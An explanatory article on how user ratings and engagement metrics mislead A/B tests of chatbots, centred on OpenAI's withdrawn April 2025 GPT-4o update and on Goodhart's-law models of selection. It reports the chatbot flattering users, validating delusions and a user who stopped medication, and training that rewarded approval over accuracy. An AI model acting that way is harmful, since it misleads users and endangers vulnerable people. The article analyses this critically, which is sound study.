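# User ratings and engagement as misleading measures in A/B tests of chatbots

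## How a chatbot update is tested on live users

An A/B test is an experiment on the live users of a product. A company splits users at random into groups, gives each group a different version, and compares what the groups do. Website and app developers relied on the method long before chatbots became popular, and companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT now use it to help decide whether to replace the underlying language model with a new version. They look at ratings, return visits and how much people write.

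The company would most like to know whether the new version serves people better, but nobody can measure that directly. Each of these quantities is a proxy metric, a measurable substitute. Proxies can mislead, because a version that flatters users or presses them to stay may get better ratings and more visits than one that gives them sounder help.

### The course of a test

The A/B test comes late in the development of an update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. Engineers train a candidate model and run it on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. Specialists in model behaviour talk with it, and the company also checks for dangerous answers. If the candidate still seems better, OpenAI releases it to a small number of users and examines their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs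 of responses, and their patterns of use.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests updates to the chatbots that play user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta randomly assigns eligible users to a test arm, which gets the updated model, or a control arm, which gets the current one. Each arm typically gets 10% of traffic, a compromise between speed, statistical power and the risk of exposing many people to a worse model. Analysts then compare the arms over one week. Their main result is the lift, the percentage by which a metric is higher for the updated model than for the current one.

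Random assignment makes it possible to attribute the difference between the groups to the new model. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes an upgrade to a conversational assistant for sports data that was evaluated without it. The developers compared one 30-day period before the upgrade with another three months later, and the share of users who came back after a week was 2.39 times as high in the later period. But the two periods fell in different phases of the sporting competitions, and the paper acknowledges that the increase cannot be attributed to the upgrade alone. If two random groups had used the two versions in the same month, the sporting calendar would have affected both alike.

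Two groups using identical chatbots will still differ a little by chance, so analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval for the lift. This is a range of values compatible with the data, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value 95% of the time. If the range excludes zero, they call the lift statistically significant. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an example from Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of the current model put a heart on about 0.1% of its responses. With a million prompts in each arm, that is about 1,000 hearts in the control arm, compared with 1,097 for one of the new variants. The lift is 9.7%, with an interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%.

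That interval is probably too narrow. Meta randomised users, but the calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, so one user who puts hearts on twenty responses counts as twenty separate pieces of evidence. If the standard error were only about 8% larger, the interval would include zero. Nie and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up each user's behaviour first and then computing the variance across users. They also use Fieller's theorem, a formula for ratios, because a lift is one uncertain number divided by another and its interval may not be symmetric.

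When a test shows a significant lift, people still decide whether to launch the update, weighing the result against earlier evaluations and the impressions of colleagues who have used the model. Some teams commit in advance to a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse by more than a set margin, however much the main metric improves. For example, a team might accept a more talkative model only if its refusal rate on harmless requests is at most one percentage point higher than the old model's.

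### What each metric records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response, and only some users choose to click. Few do, judging by the hearts on Meta AI, which are similar to the thumbs-up. Han and colleagues found that the hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a conversation on a friendly note. Nie and colleagues noticed that users of Meta's character chatbots tend to give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question before it. Users also give it at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common. Thumbs data therefore leave out most users and most of the conversation. They also miss errors that users cannot see, because someone who does not know that a dosage is wrong has no reason to press thumbs-down. Justified refusals also score poorly, since people rarely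 reward a chatbot for declining a request.

In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. This removes some of the noise in thumbs data, because the same person judges both responses to the same question. The data come only from users who are shown a pair and take the time to choose. Their choices can't reflect what happens afterwards, such as whether the advice worked or whether they would still like the chosen style after twenty more turns. Companies also pay annotators to make such comparisons before launch, but this evidence is different because annotators follow guidelines and have no stake in the answer. At Meta, annotators compared two models at every turn, and the conversation then continued with one of the two responses, selected at random so that the conversation history favoured neither model.

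Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. Companies measure it from their logs, so it includes users who never rate anything. Definitions vary. *Sports Agent* counts only people who return exactly seven days after their first active day, so a user who returns only on the sixth and eighth days counts as lost. Han and colleagues count anyone active between the eighth and the fourteenth day, which a one-week test cannot measure for users who arrive during the test. *SkillChain* (2026), on an AI shopping assistant that works from images, reports both returns within the week of the experiment and returns over a full seven days for each user. Under any of these definitions, the logs don't show whether a user came back because of good answers, habit, loneliness or an employer's subscription.

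Days active is a finer count of the same kind of behaviour. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents*, define it as the number of days in a seven-day window that a person uses the product. Their test ran for more than a month on a ByteDance chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and compared the existing suggestions for opening a conversation with personalised ones. The personalised suggestions raised clicks by 9.4% and days active by 0.18%. (The abstract gives both figures ten times too high, using a per cent sign where the results table uses per mille.) The gap makes sense because a click is an immediate reaction to the changed feature, while another day of use depends on much else in a person's week. Days active also counts a day with one abandoned question the same as a day with two hours of work.

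Conversation length can be measured in messages sent, questions per session or seconds spent on a page. Heavy users account for most of it. These measures don't show whether users wanted a longer conversation, since a person who has to ask four times for a correct table writes more than a person who gets it at once. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. Yet the company still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign of usefulness. Return visits have the same limitation as conversation length, because the log does not record why people came back.

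### Breadth and depth

Nie and colleagues condense engagement into two numbers. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which people use the chatbot. Let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if user $i$ is active on day $d$ and 0 otherwise, let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of days in the readout window, and let $n_g$ be the number of users in group $g$, which is either the test arm or the control arm. Then

$$\bar{Y}_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} Y_{i,d}, \qquad \text{breadth}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}\bar{Y}_i .$$

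Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the chatbot at all. Let $S_i$ be the total engagement of user $i$ over the window, for example the number of messages sent, and let $A_i$ be 1 if $S_i$ is above zero and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{depth}_g = \frac{\sum_{i} S_i}{\sum_{i} A_i}.$$

For both metrics the lift is

$$\text{lift} = 100 \times \left(\frac{\text{test}}{\text{control}} - 1\right)\%.$$

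Suppose that users of the current model are active on 2.0 of 7 days on average, and users of the new variant on 2.1. Breadth rises from 28.6% (2.0/7) to 30.0% (2.1/7), a relative lift of 5% (2.1/2.0 − 1). That is one more active day a week for every ten users. The extra days could come from all kinds of users or from a small group that has begun to open the app every day, and the average would be the same.

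Depth has a less obvious weakness. An arm might have 50 light users, who send 10 messages each during the window, and 50 heavy users, who send 50 each. Together they send 3,000 messages, so depth is 30 messages per user. Now suppose the new variant drives away 25 of the light users before the window opens, and everyone else writes as much as before.

| | Current model | New variant |
|---|---|---|
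| Light users active | 50 | 25 |
| Heavy users active | 50 | 50 |
| Messages in total | 3,000 | 2,750 |
| Depth (messages per active user) | 30 | 36.7 |

Depth has risen by 22%, though nobody writes more and the total has fallen by 8%, because the denominator counts only people who sent at least one message. Random assignment makes the two arms similar at the start, but the people who remain can differ because the variant influences who stays. The result also depends on when users leave. If the 25 lost users had each sent one message inside the window before giving up, they would have remained in the denominator, and depth would have fallen to 27.75.

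Breadth reflects the loss in either case because its denominator is everyone assigned to the arm. This is a good reason to read the two numbers together, as Meta does. Even when both rise, they don't show why people came more often and wrote more when they came.

### Feedback in training and feedback at launch

Companies use ratings and engagement to help choose which finished model to launch. They also use data on user behaviour to train models, and the two uses are easy to confuse. During training, a reward signal scores the model's responses, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because users cannot rate millions of draft responses, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would favour, and use its predictions as the score. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up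 and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal, and it also looked at this kind of data when it tested the updated model on users.

Han and colleagues used one reward model both to forecast user reactions and to train the chatbot. They trained the reward model on a million examples from Meta AI to predict whether a response would receive a heart. The average score it gave a new model's responses to 10,000 fixed prompts predicted how many hearts that model would receive from live users. Han and colleagues recommend holding back models that score worse, provided that separate checks cover helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They then used the same reward model to train the chatbot over about 10,000 steps. For each prompt, the procedure generated four responses and trained the chatbot on the one with the highest score.

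Using a score in training puts far more pressure on a model than using it to decide launches. A launch decision picks one of two or three models, whereas training can change the wording of every response toward whatever earns the score. When the same score is used for both, the A/B test is no longer an independent check. Developers who train a model to earn hearts and then see it earn more of them have confirmed that their training worked, but have learned little about whether users are better off.

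Keeping ratings out of training reduces this problem but does not remove it. Nie and colleagues decided that models predicting thumbs ratings and similar signals were too easy to exploit to be used directly in reinforcement learning. They relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators and used user signals only to help select training examples. Their stated goal was still to raise breadth and depth, and they tested eight successive versions on the public in about eight months. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version scores higher is also optimising for the metric, though more slowly.

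### Flattery, pressure, warmth and usefulness

A chatbot is sycophantic when it sacrifices accuracy or users' interests to tell them what they want to hear, through agreement, flattery or validation. Compliments are the most visible form, but OpenAI also counts validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, so a chatbot can be sycophantic toward a furious user without complimenting them.

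Manipulation means steering people by bypassing their judgment, for instance through guilt, false urgency or leaving out something they would want to know. It does not have to please them. A chatbot that reproaches a user for leaving is manipulative, and the user may well find this unpleasant but stay anyway.

Warmth concerns tone. In one example from Han and colleagues, a user says thank you. The ordinary reply wishes them a wonderful rest of the day, while the reply predicted to be more likely to get a heart wishes them a blessed day full of joy and love. The second reply is gushing, but the facts and advice are the same. One rough way to tell warmth from sycophancy is to ask the chatbot the same question from each side of a disagreement. A warm chatbot softens its wording for both people but gives them the same verdict, while a sycophantic one agrees with each.

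Both usefulness and flattery can bring users back to a chatbot, and an increase in return visits is fine if usefulness caused it. Someone who comes back because last month's tax advice was correct would still do so after an accountant had checked it, but a user who returns for praise of a business plan might stop once a friend points out that the plan leaves out rent. Until then, both may press thumbs-up and open the app again the next morning, so the company's log records the same two events for each of them.

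## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, to all users after it outperformed other versions in an A/B test. Four days later the company began to withdraw it because users were complaining publicly about how heavily it flattered them. OpenAI published two explanations within days, and New York Times reporters later interviewed employees about the decision. This makes it the best documented case of a chatbot failing in use after doing well in an A/B test.

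### How HH won the test

In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times report that engineers prepared many versions of GPT-4o for the update, each trained slightly differently to make the model better at science, coding and vaguer qualities like intuition. The company gave the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

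HH therefore scored higher on both users' choices and their later behavior. This agreement was weak evidence that HH was better, because flattery could raise both metrics. Agreement between two metrics is usually stronger evidence, since something that distorts one may not affect the other.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran a "vibe check" on HH, the company's term for having specialists talk with a candidate. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Either habit could have contributed to HH's lead in the A/B test, so the testers may have disliked the same behaviour that users were rewarding.

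The update, HH, had good metrics, but OpenAI's expert testers were vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI later described the question as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched HH because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

### Four days in public

The rollout began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI expected people to find the update fairly subtle, and its release notes gave little detail about the changes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

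Users complained over the weekend, often with screenshots. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Fortune described a screenshot in which the chatbot enthusiastically encouraged someone who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode, another user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

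Screenshots can't show how often the chatbot behaved like this, because people post the most striking answers. Users on X and Reddit also began to bait the model into giving such answers, according to a Wall Street Journal article published in India as Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* (2026). One user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised.

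Late on Sunday, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. This quickly softened the behaviour without any new training. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, called GG, which had been in use since late March, and the switch took about 24 hours.

The A/B result may not have been a fluke, despite the outcry. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who hated HH as OpenAI's most vocal users, and OpenAI has not published HH's ratings after the full launch. Perhaps most people went on liking it. The same person might also approve of HH in a test and object to it a week later. During the test, users saw only their own conversations and could believe a compliment. After the launch, they could compare screenshots and find that ChatGPT was telling a great many people that they were geniuses, which made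 the compliment mean much less.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI gave its first explanation on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not properly considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction but did not explain how it would measure it.

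Measuring over a longer period might not have revealed the problems with HH. A return visit the next day reflects more of a user's experience than a thumbs-up given seconds after a response, and according to the employees, HH did better on daily returns too. OpenAI would have had to wait until users tired of the flattery or suffered from the advice, and even then some might have blamed something else.

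OpenAI published a second, much more detailed explanation on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory of earlier conversations and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI suspected that together they had made the model sycophantic. It believed that the combined changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

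An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward signal scores an honest reply 0.20 points higher than a flattering one. The thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.50 points higher but has only 0.3 times the weight, so it cuts the honest reply's lead by 0.15, to 0.05. Training still favours the honest reply. Now suppose another change also shifts the balance by 0.15 towards flattery. With both changes in place, the flattering reply scores 0.10 higher, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. Engineers who tested each change separately would have seen nothing wrong, because either one alone leaves the honest reply ahead.

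OpenAI has not published the real weights or said what the primary signal was. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says each change "may have played a part" and user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect.

The second post also explains why the checks before launch missed the problem. The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, but none of the sets used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking dangerous help, so they were of little use for finding a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them.

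OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022, and that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had none in place. OpenAI said the launch was the wrong decision and promised, among other things, that testers' judgments could block future launches.

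### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Their account matches OpenAI's on the central point that the company released the update because its metrics were good, despite testers' doubts.

The accounts differ on what the testers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. According to the article, this happened before the launch decision.

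Both statements could be literally true. The team may have talked about sycophancy among themselves while the formal review recorded only that the tone was off, since excessive praise is partly a matter of tone. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But the article quotes no messages from the channel, and OpenAI's post quotes nothing from the review. OpenAI wrote its account within days, presumably with the records at hand, but it was defending itself against heavy criticism. The employees' recollections appeared seven months later, and readers cannot check who most of them were.

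What OpenAI should fix depends on which account is right. If the testers had only a vague feeling, a specific test for sycophancy might have turned it into evidence the company could act on. If the team in charge of tone had already identified the problem by name, OpenAI had the information and gave it too little weight. In that case, a new test would help only if a bad score could stop a launch.

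OpenAI wrote that test users "liked" the model, and it partly blamed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for the problem in training. The employees say that HH's daily return rate also counted in its favour, and that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by April 2025. On their account, even without the thumbs data in training, OpenAI would still have had a reason to choose the version that brought people back more often.

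The reporters give a simpler explanation of the cause than OpenAI does. They write that the teams working on ChatGPT met on the Monday of the rollback, reviewed what had gone into HH, and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This fits OpenAI's remarks about thumbs data but leaves out the other changes that the company thought might have contributed.

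### The version OpenAI went back to

GG, the March update, was sycophantic too. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for ChatGPT's annoying personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back any further because GG had also improved performance in mathematics, science and coding. Mint also describes the March version as still sycophantic.

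As companies use them, A/B tests show only whether a new version is better or worse than the current one. If the current version already flatters people, a new version can flatter them just as much without standing out. Several small increases in flattery can also pass one after another, and nobody measures the total increase unless the company keeps an old version in the comparison.

GPT-4o had been learning from users' side-by-side choices for some time. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), another Wall Street Journal article, reports that an internal shift towards relying on user feedback had helped make GPT-4o so sycophantic. According to further passages quoted on ziyunli's web page of the same title, OpenAI internally called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs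 of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices.

It is not entirely clear what was new in April. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised by the implication that OpenAI had not trained on thumbs data before, since it had collected the data for a couple of years. OpenAI's first post describes training on thumbs data as normal practice, while its second describes the thumbs-based reward signal as an addition. The company may have used the data differently before, or given it less weight.

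People who worked on the model told the Journal that this kind of training greatly increased the number of daily users. One called the increase "not a small, statistically significant bump" but a "wow" bump. Yet prerelease versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. If both reports are right, the increase probably did not come from better reasoning. It could have come from other real improvements, such as clearer explanations or better-judged length, which would please users without raising a science score. It could also have come from flattery, and it is unclear from the reports how much each contributed.

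The worst harms in the New York Times investigation are also mainly evidence about GPT-4o in general, rather than HH. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. They describe such conversations throughout the spring and summer of 2025, whereas HH was the default model for only a few days. The cases do not establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have become ill anyway and there is no comparison group.

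### Causes that one launch cannot separate

OpenAI has never published how often users preferred HH's responses, how much more often they came back, or how many people took part in the test. HH's lead may have been tiny. If 100,000 users had each compared one pair of responses and 51% had chosen HH's, the result would have been highly statistically significant, with a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, even though 49,000 people preferred the other response. Setting aside the testers' doubts for a lead that small would be a very different decision from setting them aside for a lead of 70 to 30.

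HH also differed from GG in several ways at once (how it used feedback, its memory and its data), so comparing the two can't show which of these produced the flattery. OpenAI could find out by retraining the model without each change in turn, and then without each pair in case the changes acted in combination, but it has not published such an experiment.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the damage came from training on users' approval and how much from choosing HH by it. If training caused most of the damage, a company could remove the thumbs signal and keep choosing versions by A/B test, but this would not be enough if selection matters as much. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare candidates trained with and without the thumbs signal, and record which of them users and testers would each have chosen. Some of the April candidates may have differed in this way,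 since they came from different training recipes, but OpenAI has not published their results.

According to the employees, users preferred HH's answers and came back to it more often, yet OpenAI itself judged it unfit for use within days. This refutes the general claim that a chatbot must be serving people better if they prefer its answers and return to it more often. It doesn't show how often such tests mislead, and OpenAI's earlier A/B tests may have picked the better version nearly every time. The episode is also limited evidence for trusting testers over numbers, because the public doesn't know how often OpenAI's testers had disliked a version that later turned out to be fine.

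### OpenAI's case for counting return visits

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the New York Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to start tracking how many people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial. OpenAI's researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was, and some asked why usage mattered.

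Return visits can be better evidence of a chatbot's usefulness than a demonstration, which shows a system at its best for a few minutes. Somebody who opens ChatGPT every working day has tried it on their own problems and found it worth the time. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said that return visits show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", and the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". A chatbot that repeatedly gave useless answers would presumably lose users to competitors.

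Even strong attachment to a chatbot can come from real benefit. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. However, researchers at OpenAI and MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this alone does not show which caused which.

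Return visits may be a reasonable sign that ChatGPT is useful but a poor way to choose its next version. People abandon a product that keeps failing them, so a working chatbot will probably get more return visits than a broken one. But in April 2025 OpenAI was choosing among a handful of versions that had all scored well on intelligence and safety. Versions that are about equally competent may hardly differ in usefulness, and then a difference in flattery or in eagerness to keep talking can determine which one brings more people back.

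### User signals after the rollback

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users found it cold and objected so strongly that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

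This is a goal for the whole product. New features, new markets and advertising can all help to reach it, and it does not by itself require engineers to make the chatbot more flattering. But it is demanding, given that ByteDance's personalised conversation openers raised days active by only 0.18%. If a version brings people back more often, a team that needs a 5% increase will be reluctant to reject it because a few colleagues dislike its tone.

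In early December Altman raised the alert to "code red". *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that Altman's memo called for more personalisation, greater speed and reliability, and a wider range of questions that the chatbot could answer. Work on advertising and several other products would be delayed. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman also asked for "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback from users but not professional evaluations of the responses. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, the memo also said that Altman wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking of models based on users' choices between two responses to the same prompt.

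Seven months after withdrawing HH, OpenAI was planning to rely more on the kind of data that it had partly blamed for the failure. Schechner and colleagues write that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits. He may have been right, since OpenAI by then knew what to look for and had promised to test for sycophancy before each launch. Better use of user signals could also mean filtering out approval earned by flattery. The memo shows what Altman wanted, but not how engineers then trained the models or how sycophantic those models became. In February 2026 he told employees that ChatGPT was growing by more than 10% a month again, according to a CNBC report cited by The Decoder. It is unclear whether user signals contributed to this growth, since OpenAI had also released new models in the meantime.

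OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT that month. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that company officials had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision, including one that called for Altman to be retired instead.

Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing that involved ChatGPT users. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, they allege that the company built ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that this design leads it to reinforce delusions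 and encourage dangerous behaviour. The states have yet to prove these allegations.

On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If those records include the April 2025 A/B test and become public, outsiders could learn how large HH's lead was and which users it came from.

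## Theory: how a worse version can win the test

HH beat the other versions of GPT-4o in OpenAI's A/B test, yet OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after its public release. Several mechanisms could produce this result. Each depends on assumptions that may hold for some chatbots but not others.

Most of the ways a worse version can win the test are forms of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording is more famous: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Among the chatbot versions a company has already built, the more useful ones may well have brought more people back. But once the company picks versions by how many people return, it also picks those that bring people back for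 reasons other than usefulness.

### Users who choose what they do not want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may hope someone will take the bowl away. A host who refills it assumes that people want whatever they consume. Platforms make the same assumption when they treat long sessions as a sign of happy users, and this can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness.

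In their formal model, each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the person actually wants. The user goes through a stream of items, such as videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

- $\bar{v}$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
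- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

System 2 stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar{v}-W$ from each. After that it would like to leave, but it has to wait until system 1 lets go. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of them costs the user $W$. The expected value of a session, $S$, and its expected length, $T$, are therefore

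$$S = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user never opens the app. Moreishness makes $T$ larger and $S$ smaller. With $\bar{v}=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.5$, the results are:

| Moreishness $p$ | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

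A platform that measures only session length and can change only $p$ will raise $p$ to 0.8. Sessions are then three times as long and worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds whenever only moreishness varies. They also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. Engagement and value then rise together at first, but the user still gets no value when engagement is highest.

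Whenever the most engaging version is not the most valuable one, it must either tempt people more strongly to keep going or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. A chatbot could encourage people to keep going by ending every answer with a tempting offer, or hold their interest for longer by spreading a table over four replies when one would do.

Engagement is a good guide if no version is very moreish and all versions give about the same value per item. Suppose $p$ is never above $\alpha$, and the value per item is always within $\beta$ of some typical value $v_0$. Then choosing the most engaging version costs the user at most

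$$2\beta T^* + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $T^*$ is the session length under the version that is best for the user. With $v_0=3$, $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $T^*=2$, the loss is at most 0.56, compared with a best possible value of about 4. A company in this position can reasonably choose by engagement.

The model describes feeds better than chatbots because chatbot users usually have to write the next message, which gives system 2 a chance to decide whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse users who pick the next item from several suggestions, which is closer to a chatbot that offers clickable follow-up questions. More suggestions give system 2 better options but also make it more likely that one of them appeals to system 1. The number that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, although the paper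 includes a counterexample.

The basic model also can't explain why people returned to HH more often. Moreishness never increases visits in that model, because users' system 2 correctly predicts what a visit will be like. If users differ in what else they could be doing, a more moreish version lengthens sessions but drives some people away, and a company that looked at both depth and breadth would notice. For a worse version to gain visits as well, users must overestimate what they get from it. Flattery could cause this, since a person who believes the praise will think the conversation was worth having.

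### The best of ten candidates

A company can also end up with a flattering chatbot without anyone designing it to flatter, simply by testing many versions and keeping the one with the highest score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse this kind of selection by writing the metric as the true goal plus a discrepancy:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

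Let $G$ be a version's usefulness and $\xi$ its flattery, and let the metric be their sum. Suppose the two are independent across candidates and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The metric then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten candidates beats the average candidate by $1.54 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.18, on average. Usefulness and flattery have the same distribution and count equally in the metric, so on average each accounts for half of that lead.

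If the standard deviation of flattery is twice that of usefulness, flattery accounts for four fifths of the winning version's lead, because each factor's share is proportional to its variance (4 to 1).

| | Equal spread | Flattery has twice the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's lead on the metric | 2.18 | 3.44 |
| Part due to usefulness | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Part due to flattery | 1.09 | 2.75 |
| Chance that the winner is less useful than the average candidate | 9% | 23% |

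A company that could measure usefulness directly would gain 1.54. Choosing by the metric gains less, but the winner is still more useful than average in both columns.

The winner can be worse on balance only if the flattery does harm. If flattery and usefulness vary equally among the candidates, the winner leaves users worse off only when a unit of flattery harms them more than a unit of usefulness helps them. If flattery varies twice as much, the harm need only exceed a quarter of that benefit (0.69/2.75). OpenAI's April candidates, which had all scored well on intelligence and safety, may have been closer to the second case.

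The effect of strict selection also depends on how the discrepancy between the metric and the goal is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the discrepancy is normally distributed, the relation between the two weakens only very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, the relation can reverse, so that among the top candidates a higher score goes with a worse result. For heavy-tailed discrepancies, they suggest that keeping less than about the top half may be counterproductive, even if the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9. Flattery would have a heavy tail if most training runs changed it slightly and an occasional one produced an extremely flattering model. No company has published enough results from its candidates to show whether this happens.

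Independence is also a doubtful assumption. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops it and finds that how the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other can be very important. A chatbot that avoids contradicting people will leave out some corrections they needed, so more flattery probably means less usefulness. But a more capable model might be better at both flattering people and being useful to them.

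*Valuing Winners* (2026) examines a different reason to distrust a winner's lead, known as the winner's curse. The version with the highest measured score has probably had some luck, so that score tends to be too high. A company can correct this by repeating the test on new users, but a repeat won't correct for flattery, because the new users will like it as much as the first ones did.

### A gain that comes from 2% of users

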